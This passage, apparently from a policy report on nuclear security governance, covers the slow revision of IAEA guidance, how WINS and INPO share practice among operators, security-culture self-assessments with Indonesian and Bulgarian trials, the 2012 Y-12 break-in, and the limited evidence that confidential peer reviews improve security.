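The guide also lists the attacker characteristics to consider, including motive, numbers, weapons, vehicles, computer skills and help from insiders. An appendix contains a model design basis threat, so officials can see what a finished document looks like without reading a real one, which the IAEA advises states to protect as sensitive information.

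In this example about an invented research reactor called Northfield, the sentences on the left could appear in published guidance, while those on the right would belong in secret files.

| Public | Secret |
|---|---|
| The state should consider attackers who have help from an insider. | The threat includes one insider on the evening maintenance shift. |
| A threat statement should describe the attackers' numbers and weapons. | Northfield must be able to defeat five attackers with rifles. |
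| The authorities should consider attacks from a distance, such as by drone. | The threat includes a drone carrying up to three kilograms of explosive. |
| The operator should develop attack scenarios and design its protection to counter them. | In scenario 4, the attackers disable the north gate's cameras before cutting the fence. |
| The state should plan for threats beyond the design basis. | Against six or more attackers, Northfield depends on soldiers stationed forty minutes away. |

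The public sentences would suit almost any reactor, while the secret ones contain numbers, places and limits. The limits are especially useful to an attacker, who would bring eight people if he knew that Northfield had prepared for five. Omissions can be just as revealing, since a threat description that left out computer attacks would suggest a way in. Blacking out a few figures therefore wouldn't make the document safe to publish, but Northfield's government could safely announce that it exists and that officials reviewed it last year.

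The same distinction applies to model weights. RAND's five classes of attacker can be public because they describe people any AI developer might face, but a developer's list of the attacks it cannot yet stop should be secret.

### The price of consensus

The next revision of No. 13 is scheduled to take about ten years. The IAEA began reviewing the text in July 2019. The committee recommended a limited revision in late 2020 but approved the document preparation profile only in December 2024. The schedule allows for drafting until February 2027, comments from member states between July and October 2027, and final committee approval in June 2028. Publication should follow in the second quarter of 2029, about eighteen years after the current edition. Earlier gaps between revisions ranged from two to about twelve years.

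Computer security is an example of the gaps such a delay can leave. Lackner found that No. 13 mentions "cyber attack" in only two paragraphs and never uses the term "computer security", although digital systems are now used in nearly every part of a nuclear plant. She recommends adding the subject throughout the text, because a separate chapter might make it look optional.

The need for consensus also leads to broad wording. No. 13 leaves each state to choose its style of regulation, and the IAEA wants the revision to keep the same structure and level of detail. Its reviewers are also instructed to rephrase or delete statements likely to harm the agency politically or financially. Some subjects may be too divisive for quick agreement. In March 2026, four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU (2026) was still asking for progress on reviewing the guidance for armed conflict.

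A project can go ahead even if one state objects. In 2019 one state did not want the Series to include a guide on checking the trustworthiness of staff. Most of the committee supported the guide, and by December 2023 a draft had reached its first committee review.

Lackner accepts slow, modest revision because governments need time to change their laws and regulations, and a more ambitious text would take longer to adopt, perhaps until the next revision was due. Bunn and colleagues, whose proposals she discusses, favour more extensive changes that draw on the Nuclear Security Summits of 2010 to 2016. Lackner's case is stronger for the general principles, which change little, than for computer security, where attackers' methods change within months.

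The tiers partly solve the problem, because the IAEA can update detailed guidance without changing the Recommendations. Between January 2011 and late 2024 it issued 29 new volumes and seven revisions, several of them on computer security. In 2025 the committee approved revising a technical guide to cover AI and cloud computing, according to WNTI's *Chair's report* (2025). If the committee agrees, technical guides can take a fast track that skips review by member states. But laws and agreements usually cite INFCIRC/225 rather than these lower tiers, so the newest advice tends to have the least legal force.

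## How do nuclear operators exchange security practice?

The people who run a plant's guard force or computer defences rarely attend the IAEA's committee meetings, and they can't wait ten years for a revised volume of its guidance. Since 2008 many of them have compared methods through the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a non-governmental membership organisation in Vienna. Its founders took the idea from two industry bodies that review reactor safety, the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Like them, WINS shares lessons among operators, but it puts much less pressure on plants to improve than INPO does.

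### Why WINS began outside the IAEA

Charles Curtis proposed the new organisation in 2005 at the annual meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, an American professional society. He was then president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Governments had started many programmes to keep nuclear material from terrorists. But Curtis recalled in *NTI President Charles B. Curtis speaks at the 50th Annual meeting* that nobody had a formal plan to identify the world's best security practices and bring them to every site. He thought practitioners could do this voluntarily, and that regulators could not do it efficiently.

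In Hall's *NTI at 20*, Corey Hinderstein, whom NTI hired in 2006 to help create WINS, describes the same problem as a gap between practitioners and policymakers. Staff at plants, laboratories and universities knew what worked but had no way to collect and share that knowledge. The IAEA deals mainly with governments, and a delegate to its guidance committee has to defend a national position, whereas a security manager at a WINS workshop can explain why a new alarm system disappointed him. WINS can also tell an organisation how good its security is. The IAEA's role prevents it from setting standards for benchmarking success, according to *Promoting Excellence and Demonstrated Competence for Nuclear Security Training*.

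The founders of the World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS) wanted the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a partner. They launched WINS at the IAEA's General Conference on 29 September 2008, where the agency's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, spoke in support. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gave $3 million from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, and the US Department of Energy matched it. Norway pledged $100,000 to help practitioners from developing countries take part, and Canada also gave a founding grant. WINS has been independent of the IAEA from the start, but it has always needed money from governments.

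### Guides, workshops, certificates and evaluations

WINS published its first best practice guide, on security culture, in 2009 and had produced 38 guides by the end of 2023. The process usually starts with a workshop at which practitioners describe how they handle a problem. WINS staff then draft a guide, publish it for members and revise it as comments arrive. Outside experts and sponsors also contribute. For example, the US Department of Energy supported the preparation of WINS's *Nuclear Transport Security*, although the guide presents only the views of WINS. No committee of governments has to approve the text, so WINS can publish faster than the IAEA, but its guides lack the authority that such approval gives.

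Most WINS guides are for members only, though some, such as *Security of Industrial Radiography Sources*, are openly available. Membership is free, and staff check each applicant's credentials in two stages. This keeps out casual readers, but an organisation with thousands of members, including students, cannot count on keeping a document from a determined attacker. WINS therefore promises never to acquire, store or share sensitive information about its members. Its code of conduct requires members who exchange such information with each other to keep it private, and the person who provides it should specify who may see it and for how long. WINS can expel a member who breaks the code.

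Every guide includes a questionnaire and a scale on which an organisation can grade itself. The scale runs from "Ineffective" to "World Class", according to WINS's *The Journey So Far* (2015). In an invented example, a question might be whether a site cancels an employee's pass on the day she resigns. A site that cancels passes only when a manager remembers would belong near the bottom of the scale, while one that cancels them the same day and searches its records every week for any it missed would belong near the top. Some guides add a survey of staff attitudes that managers can use to study security culture. The answers stay with the organisation, so its managers have little reason to overrate it, but nobody corrects them if they do.

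Workshops let people practise decisions together without describing their own sites. In a 2023 WINS exercise, participants played control room operators during physical and computer attacks on an imaginary convoy carrying a fuelled micro-reactor by road. At a workshop in Mexico in 2025, 29 people from six countries played outside evaluators assessing a facility's computer security. WINS has also hired actors to perform scenes in which colleagues misunderstand one another or ignore a warning. A fictional case lets managers criticise freely and lets everyone discuss a mistake without learning whose plant made it.

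The WINS Academy, which opened in 2014, teaches security management online and certifies those who pass a supervised exam. In 2025 it issued 326 certificates, and it had 1,457 alumni by the end of the year. It gave out 343 scholarships but sold only 96 full courses, which suggests that few employers yet consider the certificate worth paying for. WINS had hoped that by 2020 regulators would increasingly require such qualifications for important security jobs. A certificate is evidence of what a manager knows, but her plant may still refuse to buy the cameras she asks for.

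WINS's evaluation service comes closest to peer review. Experts recruited by WINS visit a site at the host's request and expense, examine a subject such as security culture or computer security, and recommend improvements. In 2012 a team spent five days at Canada's Chalk River Laboratories, interviewed employees throughout the organisation and gave management a report. The findings belong only to the host. Few organisations buy the service. WINS's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) mentions two commercial evaluations in 2023.

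### Who belongs and who pays

WINS had 10,406 members in 169 countries at the end of 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the 1,284 who joined that year, the largest groups came from Nigeria and the United Kingdom. Members work for operators, regulators, universities, police forces and suppliers, among others.

Active participation is much smaller. The 17 events of 2025 drew 713 participants, 419 of whom attended webinars. Only 29% of participants came from industry. In the member survey, respondents on average rated the statement that WINS had strengthened their competence 4.1 out of 5. About 650 people answered, roughly 6% of the membership, and those who value WINS were probably more likely to reply.

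The institute's income was €3.91 million in 2025, slightly below the €4.05 million reported in WINS's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). About nine-tenths came from delivering programmes, many of them for governments. Norway, for instance, pays for a project on cooperation in West Africa, and Sweden's radiation safety authority has funded scholarships for Ukrainians. The money WINS held for future project work fell by a third during the year, from €4.13 million to €2.75 million. Its operating reserve is €150,000, enough for about two weeks of spending. WINS therefore has to consider what its funders will pay for, and offending the people it advises would be financially risky.

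### How INPO evaluates a plant

American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission had urged the industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees studied how INPO changed the way these companies ran their reactors.

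In a typical evaluation, INPO sends a team of roughly twenty people to a plant for two weeks, about every two years. Some work for INPO, and others are peers on loan from other power companies, such as reactor operators or maintenance managers. They watch crews in the control room, follow repair jobs, read records and question staff. Because the peers do the same work at their own plants, they notice shortcuts that an auditor might miss. They also take ideas back with them. At the end, the team presents its findings to the plant's managers and the company's chief executive. The company must respond with a plan to correct the problems, and the next team checks the results.

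INPO also rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. It keeps the ratings from the public, but the chief executives hear how one another's plants have done at a closed meeting each year. Rees found this a powerful incentive. Executives who might have left a technical report to their engineers did not want to receive a poor grade in front of the heads of every other nuclear company.

A bad rating can also raise what a plant's owner pays for insurance. The owners insure one another through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined this link in *Deep Water* (2011), when it considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling.

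The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also inspects plants itself and can fine a company or close its plant. Its staff may read INPO's evaluation reports at the plant, but INPO does not hand them over for publication. Rees argued that INPO owes much of its influence to the regulator's enforcement power, since a company that ignores its peers may have to deal with the government instead.

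The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the regulator mattered. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then put strong pressure on the owner, Philadelphia Electric, which helped to remove the company's president and chairman in 1988.

Operators around the world founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. Its teams come from outside the host organisation and review companies as well as individual plants. According to WANO's *Peer Review*, they report on strengths and areas for improvement in safety and reliability. WANO's members answer to dozens of national regulators, so no single regulator backs it in the way the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs the Institute of Nuclear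 Power Operations (INPO).

### Does shared fate extend to security?

Rees took his title from the idea that every nuclear company is a hostage of every other. After Three Mile Island, the US government imposed expensive new requirements on plants that had done nothing wrong, and public confidence in all of them fell. The effect can cross borders, as when Germany permanently closed eight reactors after the Fukushima accident. A well-run company therefore has a selfish reason to help a badly run one, and to complain when it doesn't improve.

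WINS's founders applied this argument to theft. Sam Nunn, a former US senator and co-chairman of NTI, warned in the Council of American Ambassadors' *The World Institute for Nuclear Security* that a terrorist nuclear attack anywhere would damage the whole nuclear community, wherever the material came from. He added that terrorists "will go where that material is most vulnerable". Accidents are different, because a faulty valve at one plant does not become more likely to fail when a neighbouring plant replaces its own.

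Suppose that thieves want enough plutonium for a bomb and will attack whichever of two stores is easier to enter. A second fence at the better-guarded store would not reduce the danger of a bomb, because the thieves would still go to the other one. If the owner of the better-guarded store helped the weaker one improve, the thieves would face a harder task at either store. Since a bomb made from either store's plutonium could hurt both owners, the owner of the better-guarded store gains more from giving this help than from adding the fence. For material of this kind, the case for sharing security practice is at least as strong as the case for sharing safety practice.

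The incentive to share is weaker for attacks that mainly harm the victim. If criminals want to extort money from one power company, a rival may be content to remain the harder target and not share its methods. A security failure may also do little harm to other companies' reputations. In 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, where the US government stores highly enriched uranium. The guard company lost its contract, but power reactors elsewhere kept running. The intruders stole nothing, so the case doesn't show how the public would react to a successful theft. When Nunn wrote in 2008, no major security lapse had ever caused a catastrophe. INPO and WANO were each founded after an accident that frightened their members, whereas WINS has had to persuade operators by warning of a disaster that hasn't happened.

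Secrecy can also keep outsiders from learning from security failures. Engineers can publish the cause of an accident, but the useful facts about a break-in may include how the intruders avoided a sensor that other sites still use. The government may classify those facts, or the operator may hide them out of embarrassment, and outsiders may not even know that the break-in occurred. Curtis said that the first WINS workshops had shown that practitioners could share best practices without revealing sensitive information. That is probably true of general methods, such as how to supervise contractors, but it is harder to believe of a particular weakness that nobody has yet repaired.

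### The pressures that WINS lacks

Shared fate gives companies a reason to care about one another's performance, but they also need a way to learn about it and act on it, which INPO provides.

| | INPO | WINS |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | All companies that operate commercial reactors in the United States | Mostly individuals, who join free |
| Outside evaluation | Regular, for every plant | When an organisation orders and pays for one |
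| Comparison | Chief executives hear one another's ratings | Only the host receives the findings |
| Cost of a poor result | Higher insurance premiums, embarrassment before peers | Whatever the host's own managers decide |
| Link to the regulator | Regulator may read the reports on site | No automatic disclosure |

The people who join WINS often already care about security, and they may have no control over their employer's budget. The companies that most need advice can decline an evaluation without their competitors knowing. Plants still have to satisfy their national security regulators, but without peer pressure, WINS has little influence over a company that meets the legal minimum and does not want to do more.

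WINS has tried to close some of these gaps. In 2012 it published a paper on using market mechanisms to improve security at commercial power plants. It also wanted some countries to have a growing programme of security peer review among operators by 2020. Nunn reported in *Remarks by Former Senator Sam Nunn* that by its tenth anniversary in 2018, WINS was developing such a programme with WANO's help. An article in Nuclear Engineering International quoted a call for the same corporate peer review in security that had existed for years in safety. Yet WINS still acknowledges, in describing its evaluation service, that operators have very few ways to review one another's security. A new corporate membership programme might eventually give WINS more influence over companies, if their directors take part.

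Copying INPO's ratings would be risky. A leaked list of reactors with poor maintenance would embarrass their owners, but a leaked list of the worst-guarded plutonium stores would help thieves choose a target. Governments would also hesitate to let foreign executives hear security ratings. Some of INPO's methods need less disclosure. For example, operators could agree to regular evaluations, and chief executives could tell one another whether they had followed the evaluators' advice without revealing what it was.

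### Curtis's remark about AI

Curtis, the first chairman of WINS's board, spoke at the organization's 15th anniversary event in Vienna in mid-December 2023. In the part of his speech that NTI published, he noted that worries about AI, machine learning and advances in cyber technology and biology had led people to call for guardrails and regulation. He considered those steps important but not enough on their own, and said the lesson of WINS was that "we need best practices for addressing these issues, too".

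Curtis was speaking as a founder at a celebration, and his evidence was that many countries had voluntarily adopted best practices because of WINS's work. The institute's surveys give that claim some support, but they rely on what members report about themselves. His remark also leaves open what kind of organisation AI companies would need. Nuclear operators who attend a WINS workshop already work under licences and security rules, and a regulator can punish them for ignoring these. AI developers could adopt the workshops and guides fairly easily, but they would have to rely more on best practices for security wherever no regulator enforces a minimum.

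## What is security culture, and can it be measured?

Security culture is the set of shared beliefs and habits that lead an organisation's staff to take security seriously. Some weaknesses remain after reviews and workshops because they lie in what staff do when no visitor is present. For example, a thief may get into a plant that has good sensors and follows every recommended procedure if the guards have stopped believing the alarms. The IAEA has developed a model of security culture and a method that operators can use to assess their own. The method can reveal misunderstandings that managers have missed, but the published trials do not show that a plant with high scores is harder to steal from.

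### The IAEA's model

The model first appeared in the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008), No. 7 in the Nuclear Security Series. It builds on the work of Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist who divided culture into three layers. The deepest layer consists of assumptions that people take for granted and seldom discuss. The middle layer consists of the values that leaders profess, and the surface layer consists of things a visitor can observe, such as documents, equipment and behaviour. The IAEA split the surface layer into three, so its model has five parts.

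| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and attitudes | A credible threat exists, and nuclear security is important |
| Principles for decisions and behaviour | Motivation, leadership, responsibility, competence, learning |
| Management systems | 17 characteristics, including training, maintenance and checks on whether staff are trustworthy |
| Leadership behaviour | 8 characteristics, including use of authority, communication and oversight |
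| Personnel behaviour | 5 characteristics: professional conduct, accountability, adherence to procedures, teamwork, vigilance |

The other parts depend on the beliefs. An employee who thinks that nobody would ever attack the plant will probably regard badge checks as a nuisance and hold the door for a colleague who left his badge at home. Her managers can order her to check badges, but they can't make her believe in the threat. Assessors have to infer beliefs from what people do, write and say.

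### Openness and the need to know

Much of the thinking on security culture came from nuclear safety. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 showed how much harm poor human performance could do, and in the 1990s the industry used Schein's ideas to develop the concept of safety culture. The IAEA then adapted that work for security. Both cultures encourage staff to question what they see, work carefully and speak frankly to their managers.

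Safety culture and security culture conflict over who should hear about a problem. According to the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series No. 7, safety culture urges everyone to share information openly, whereas security culture requires staff to restrict it to authorised people who need to know. If a plant tells all its employees that the camera on the north fence is broken, it may be telling one who is planning a theft. But if it tells too few people, the next shift of guards won't know to watch that stretch of fence. A plant can reduce the conflict by letting anyone report a fault, limiting who receives the details, and telling the person who reported the fault once it is fixed.

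Attitudes to blame are another difficulty. Safety managers try to ask what went wrong rather than who was at fault, because workers who fear blame hide their mistakes. The IAEA recommends the same approach for security events. That works when a guard forgets to lock a gate, but if someone left it open for an accomplice, the plant has to find out who did it. Staff must also trust their colleagues enough to work as a team and still report them if they behave oddly.

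### How a self-assessment works

The method is in the IAEA's *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities*, published in 2017 as No. 28-T. It has six stages:

1. Senior managers announce the assessment and appoint a team from different departments.
2. The team and the managers agree on a plan.
3. The team collects information through a survey, interviews, documents and observation.
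4. It compares the results and looks for causes.
5. It sorts its conclusions into red for serious problems, yellow for gaps and green for strengths.
6. It reports to managers and staff, and the managers adopt an action plan.

The team starts from indicators, which are short descriptions of what people in a good security culture would do or have. No. 28-T lists more than 300 for the 30 characteristics in the model, including that top managers periodically visit training sessions and that few people miss security training. The team normally focuses on a subject that an audit or incident has shown to be weak, and turns 25 to 35 indicators into survey statements. Each statement should make a single point. Some should be about the respondent's own experience, since a technician may know whether she finds the instructions easy to follow but not whether everyone else does.

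The IAEA suggests surveying 40–50% of the main workforce. Employees rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) and put the anonymous form in a sealed box. Anyone who chooses 4, the neutral answer, should explain why, and anyone who knows nothing about the subject can mark it as not applicable. The team then averages the scores for each statement. An average below 4 is red, 4 to 5 is yellow and above 5 is green. The team also plots the answers, because an average can hide a split between employees who agree and employees who disagree.

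The team uses interviews to explore the reasons behind the scores. It usually speaks to 5–10% of the people it is studying, in private, and avoids using interviewers from the interviewee's own chain of command. It prepares some questions but lets the conversation develop. It also reads policies, training records and reports of past incidents to compare the official rules with what staff describe, and watches meetings, shift changes and emergency drills. The IAEA notes that older records of observations are often more reliable than those made during a well-publicised assessment, because people behave differently when someone is watching them.

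During the analysis, the team lists possible explanations and tries to eliminate them. In one of the IAEA's hypothetical cases, many employees agree that their organisation values security and many others disagree. The team first suspects that guards and other staff see things differently, or that recent recruits have not yet adopted the organisation's habits. Further interviews rule out both explanations. The team concludes that messages from management are not reaching everyone and that senior managers are setting a bad example, perhaps through a tradition of excusing senior staff and important visitors from tedious checks.

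Senior managers are responsible for the action plan. The IAEA advises them to start with a specific problem instead of announcing that they will change the culture, and to build on what already works. *Enhancing Nuclear Security Culture in Organizations* (IAEA, 2021) covers such improvements in more detail. Later surveys should repeat some of the original statements so that the plant can see whether the answers change.

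### When managers and guards disagree

Suppose a plant wants to know whether it repairs security equipment promptly, one of the IAEA's indicators. The team asks 20 managers and 20 guards to respond to the statement "When security equipment breaks at my site, someone repairs it promptly." The IAEA's sample form separates only security staff from everyone else, so the team adds a box for managers. The results in the table are invented.

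| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 5.95 (green) |
| Guards | 2 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.00 (red) |

The combined average is about 4.5, a yellow score that describes neither group. If the team had also surveyed 40 office workers who answered as the managers did, the average would have risen to 5.2 and the statement would have been green, even with the guards' answers unchanged.

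The guards may be right, but the team can't yet be sure. Managers may consider a fault dealt with once they have signed the repair order, while guards may not until the camera works. The two groups may also mean different things by "promptly", or the guards may be giving everything low ratings because they are angry about their pay.

To find out, the team can ask both groups about the last few breakdowns and then check the maintenance log. If the log shows that cameras typically stay broken for six weeks, the guards answered accurately and the managers did not know about the delays. The action plan could set a maximum repair time and send the plant director a weekly list of overdue repairs. At the next assessment, the team should check the log again as well as the scores, because a reassuring speech might improve the scores even if repairs are no faster.

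### What the published trials found

Indonesia has published the most detailed results. *Initiating NSC Self Assessments in Indonesia Operators Level Experiences* (Khairul, 2024) reports that IPPAS teams recommended in 2001 and 2007 that the country improve its security culture. The national nuclear energy agency, BATAN, started promoting the subject in 2010 and tested a draft of the IAEA method at its three research reactors in 2012–13. *Nuclear Security Culture and BATAN's Assessment* (Antariksawan, 2016) reports that the agency surveyed 624 people and interviewed 128. Staff generally gave good scores for following procedures, but few understood how the agency rewarded good security work. The interviews also showed that only security personnel had the written security procedures, and that employees did not fully understand why badges mattered.

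BATAN carried out a second assessment in 2015 at a reactor, a fuel technology centre and a radioactive waste centre on one site. *Conducting Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessments in Nuclear Research Facilities* (Antariksawan, Khairul and colleagues, 2018) describes a survey of 277 people, about 52% of the staff. They were 36 security staff, 43 managers and 198 researchers and administrators. The survey's 30 statements covered twelve of the model's 30 characteristics. The team chose some of these characteristics partly because a questionnaire could assess them easily.

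The overall average was 5.25. Eleven characteristics were green, and motivation was yellow at 4.60, again partly because staff saw no clear rewards for good security work. About 18% of respondents disagreed that their superior made time to guide them on security. Researchers and administrators gave lower scores than managers and security staff, and in interviews some of them said that security was the guards' job. Many had never received any information about it. BATAN could act on that finding by training them, but its managers could learn little from the overall average about what to do.

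The two Indonesian trials covered different facilities and used different survey statements, so their scores cannot show whether the culture improved. Early results from the second trial suggested that communication about security had improved since the first. The complaint about rewards came up in both trials.

In 2014, Bulgaria's Kozloduy plant became the first nuclear power station to test the method, according to *Self-Assessment of Nuclear Security Culture at Kozloduy NPP (Bulgaria)* (Khripunov and Yankov, 2016). The plant gave survey forms to 600 employees, about 15% of its workforce, and interviewed 20. Antariksawan and colleagues report that the plant concluded the exercise had revealed areas to improve and had itself improved security. Yankov worked in the plant's security division, and most of the Indonesian evidence also comes from the organisation that assessed itself. These insiders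 know their sites well but have an interest in reporting that the work was worthwhile.

Other organisations have used parts of the method or adapted the model:

- A Hungarian instrument company ran only the survey, and *Nuclear Security Culture Self-Assessment in a Radioactive Material Associated Facility* explains that the results may not be made public.
- BATAN extended the method in 2018 to users of radioactive sources, and planned to survey 353 employees and interview 60, according to *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture of Radioactive Source Users in BATAN* (2020).
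- In Malaysia, researchers surveyed 117 radiological staff for *Nuclear security culture assessment of medical facilities in Malaysia*.

A South Korean survey of 858 nuclear power workers, which used a different questionnaire, found that security awareness rose with age until workers reached their fifties, and that workers were dissatisfied with how management motivated them. This dissatisfaction resembles the Indonesian complaint, so the problem may not be limited to one agency.

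### Do high scores mean better security?

Employees usually know which answer their employer would like. The IAEA's advice to use only positive statements makes this problem worse, because agreeing always flatters the plant. A tired or cautious worker who marks 6 for every statement makes the plant look excellent. Anonymity helps, but a guard on a small team may still worry that managers will recognise his comments. In the second Indonesian trial, some people held back even in interviews, and the team concluded that its interviewers needed more training. Outside interviewers might get franker answers, but the plant would have to trust them with its secrets.

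Scores are also hard to compare between countries. Antariksawan and colleagues suggest that Indonesian expectations of fatherly leadership may have influenced what staff wrote about their managers. Even at a single plant, good training could lower scores, because staff who have learned to spot faults may become more critical.

The larger gap in the evidence is that the published results of these trials don't compare survey scores with performance in security tests. The Indonesian team watched a joint training exercise, but used it mainly to supplement the survey. A plant could do more by sending a tester without a badge through ten departments and counting how many people challenge him in each. If the departments with high vigilance scores challenged him no more often than the others, the survey would be measuring opinions about vigilance rather than how vigilant people are. Some operators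 may have made this comparison and, with good reason, kept the results secret.

Until such evidence appears, a self-assessment is most useful for finding problems that a team can then check by other means. The IAEA warns that quantifying the results too precisely could mislead. If a regulator made the average score a target, managers would have a reason to coach their staff on the answers.

### The intrusion at Y-12

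The 2012 break-in at the Y-12 complex shows that poor habits can defeat expensive protection. Before dawn on 28 July, three peace activists reached the uranium store, a building that had cost about $549 million. They painted slogans on it, splashed it with blood and struck it with a hammer.

The Energy Department's inspector general published a report that August. The fence sensors had worked, but guards were used to frequent false alarms and responded poorly. A camera that covered the area had been broken for about six months, and the site had a backlog of other security repairs. Guards inside the building heard the hammering and assumed it was maintenance, which often took place without anyone telling them. The first officer to reach the activists did not secure the scene, and let them move about and take things from their bags.

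Each failure made the next more likely. When a sensor gives many false alarms, a guard who treats every alarm as an attack soon looks foolish, so he learns to assume it was an animal or the wind. He could check with a camera, but if the camera stays broken for months, he may conclude that his managers are not very worried either. The site used patrols to make up for broken equipment, and this temporary measure became normal. Some federal officials had known about the faults but believed a new approach to supervising contractors left them little room to intervene.

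A frank survey of the guards might have exposed the problem, particularly if it had included the statement about prompt repairs. But the repair backlog was already on record, so managers should have treated broken cameras as urgent without needing a survey.

Test results can mislead too, because staff sometimes see the tests in advance. A month after the break-in, a federal inspector at Y-12 found a copy of a written security test, with the answers, in a guard's patrol vehicle. In 2004, the inspector general had reported that guards there saw the planned scenarios before a mock attack in 2003. Researchers who want to compare culture scores with test results would therefore need tests that staff have not already seen.

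### Bunn and Sagan on insiders

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), by the American nuclear security specialists Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, collects similar failures. An insider is someone who uses authorised access to steal or cause damage, or to help others do so. The guide also draws on cases from outside the nuclear industry, because nuclear organisations rarely publish their own. Several of its ten lessons concern culture.

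"A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats" warns managers not to assume that serious insider threats exist only in other organisations. Two Sikh bodyguards killed Indira Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, in 1984. After the army attacked the Sikhs' holiest temple, her security staff had recognised that some guards might be dangerous, but Sikh guards stayed on her protection team. Managers at a nuclear plant might make a similar mistake by exempting a trusted engineer from a search because he has worked there for twenty years.

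Colleagues often notice warning signs and do nothing. People who worked with Nidal Hasan, an army psychiatrist, had seen disturbing behaviour before he killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Reporting a colleague is unpleasant, and each person may know only part of the story or expect someone else to act. An organisation therefore needs to make reporting easy and treat the person reported fairly, or staff will stay silent to protect a colleague who may only be going through a hard time.

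Bunn and Sagan also connect security with how an organisation treats its employees. They cite research on computer sabotage in which most insiders had acted after a setback at work, such as a dismissal or a dispute with a manager. Listening to complaints can therefore reduce a threat that more cameras would not. They also advise managers not to assume that staff follow the rules, especially when a rule slows work down and nobody checks compliance. If technicians prop open a secure door because the lock takes a minute to open, installing a faster lock may help more than reminding them to be vigilant.

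## Does voluntary, confidential review make nuclear sites more secure?

Nobody has shown publicly that voluntary, confidential review makes nuclear sites more secure. The best available evidence is that some governments tightened their rules after a review and said the review had helped. Their account is plausible, but it doesn't show that plutonium is now harder to steal. Better evidence could include fewer thefts, better results in mock attacks, changed laws, or proof that countries followed the advice. Governments keep most of this information secret, and those that publish some of it tend to take security seriously already.

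### Thefts and mock attacks

Serious nuclear thefts are so rare that we can learn little about any one country by counting them. Suppose a country has a 2% chance of a serious theft each year and a review halves this risk. Its chance of going ten years without a theft rises from about 82% to about 90%, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the review worked.

Researchers could pool data from many countries, but they would need complete records. Governments choose whether to report to the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, and it can't include thefts that nobody notices. A good review might increase the number of recorded thefts, because a plant that starts to count its material more carefully will discover losses it used to miss.

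Mock attacks, known as force-on-force exercises, would be a more direct test. One team tries to reach a target while the guards try to stop it. Comparing similar exercises from before and after a review would show whether a site's guards had improved. Operators have good reason to keep the results secret, since an exercise in which the guards failed shows attackers what works.

Many governments do not require such tests. NTI's *What the data shows*, which presents the findings of its 2026 Nuclear Security Index, reports that only 12 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material require both evaluations against realistic threats and regular force-on-force exercises. Operators elsewhere may hold exercises voluntarily, but a researcher could not count on finding comparable results from before and after a mission.

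Even good records would need careful reading. IPPAS teams admired the practice of running exercises against attackers stronger than the design basis threat, without blaming anyone for the outcome, and the IAEA published it in its brochure. Guards can learn a great deal from losing these exercises, so a site that adopts the practice could have a worse record while its guards improve.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes yearly totals for its mock attacks on power plants without describing how the attackers got in, so some openness is possible. But those totals can't measure the effect of the two IPPAS missions to the United States, because the teams visited a research reactor and a national laboratory, not power plants.

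### Finland and other repeat hosts

Finland is the clearest example of a government linking a review to a change in the law. It hosted missions in 2009, 2012 and 2022. Petteri Tiippana, the head of its nuclear regulator, wrote in the IAEA's 2023 brochure that the latest mission had produced excellent recommendations and that officials were using the findings as they renewed the Nuclear Energy Act. Finland has also lent experts to missions elsewhere, and Tiippana thought that what they learned could improve security at home.

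His statement is useful evidence because he led the body that had to act on the advice. But he did not say which provisions came from the review, and he was writing for a brochure celebrating the hundredth mission. Finland was already rewriting the act, so some of the changes might have happened anyway.

Independent researchers have also recorded improvements in Finland. According to NTI, between 2018 and 2026 Finland strengthened its requirements for testing security systems, teaching staff about insider threats, assessing security culture, and holding joint exercises between site guards and outside forces. That period began four years before the 2022 mission, so the mission cannot explain all of the changes. Since 2023, only Finland and Switzerland have introduced a requirement to hold the joint exercises every year. Both have hosted IPPAS missions, but so have about sixty other countries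 that did not introduce the requirement in that period, some of which may already have had it.

The United Kingdom's record comes closer to showing that a host acted on advice, because the team that returned in 2016 examined the country's response to the 2011 mission. Daily Energy Insider's *IAEA missions seek to improve nuclear security* quotes Robin Grimes, then chief scientific adviser at the Foreign Office, who called the missions valuable and said they had identified good practices Britain could share. He did not say how many recommendations Britain had carried out. A government could report that it had completed nine of eleven recommendations, for example, without naming any weaknesses. That would reveal almost nothing to an attacker, but the public would also need to know whether the remaining two recommendations were trivial.

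By the end of 2024 the IAEA had carried out 108 missions in 63 countries, so roughly 45 missions went to countries that had already hosted one. The agency must therefore know a good deal about what hosts do with its advice. Without identifying anyone, it could publish the overall share of its recommendations that hosts had carried out, which would be better evidence than testimonials.

### Belgium and the sabotage at Doel 4

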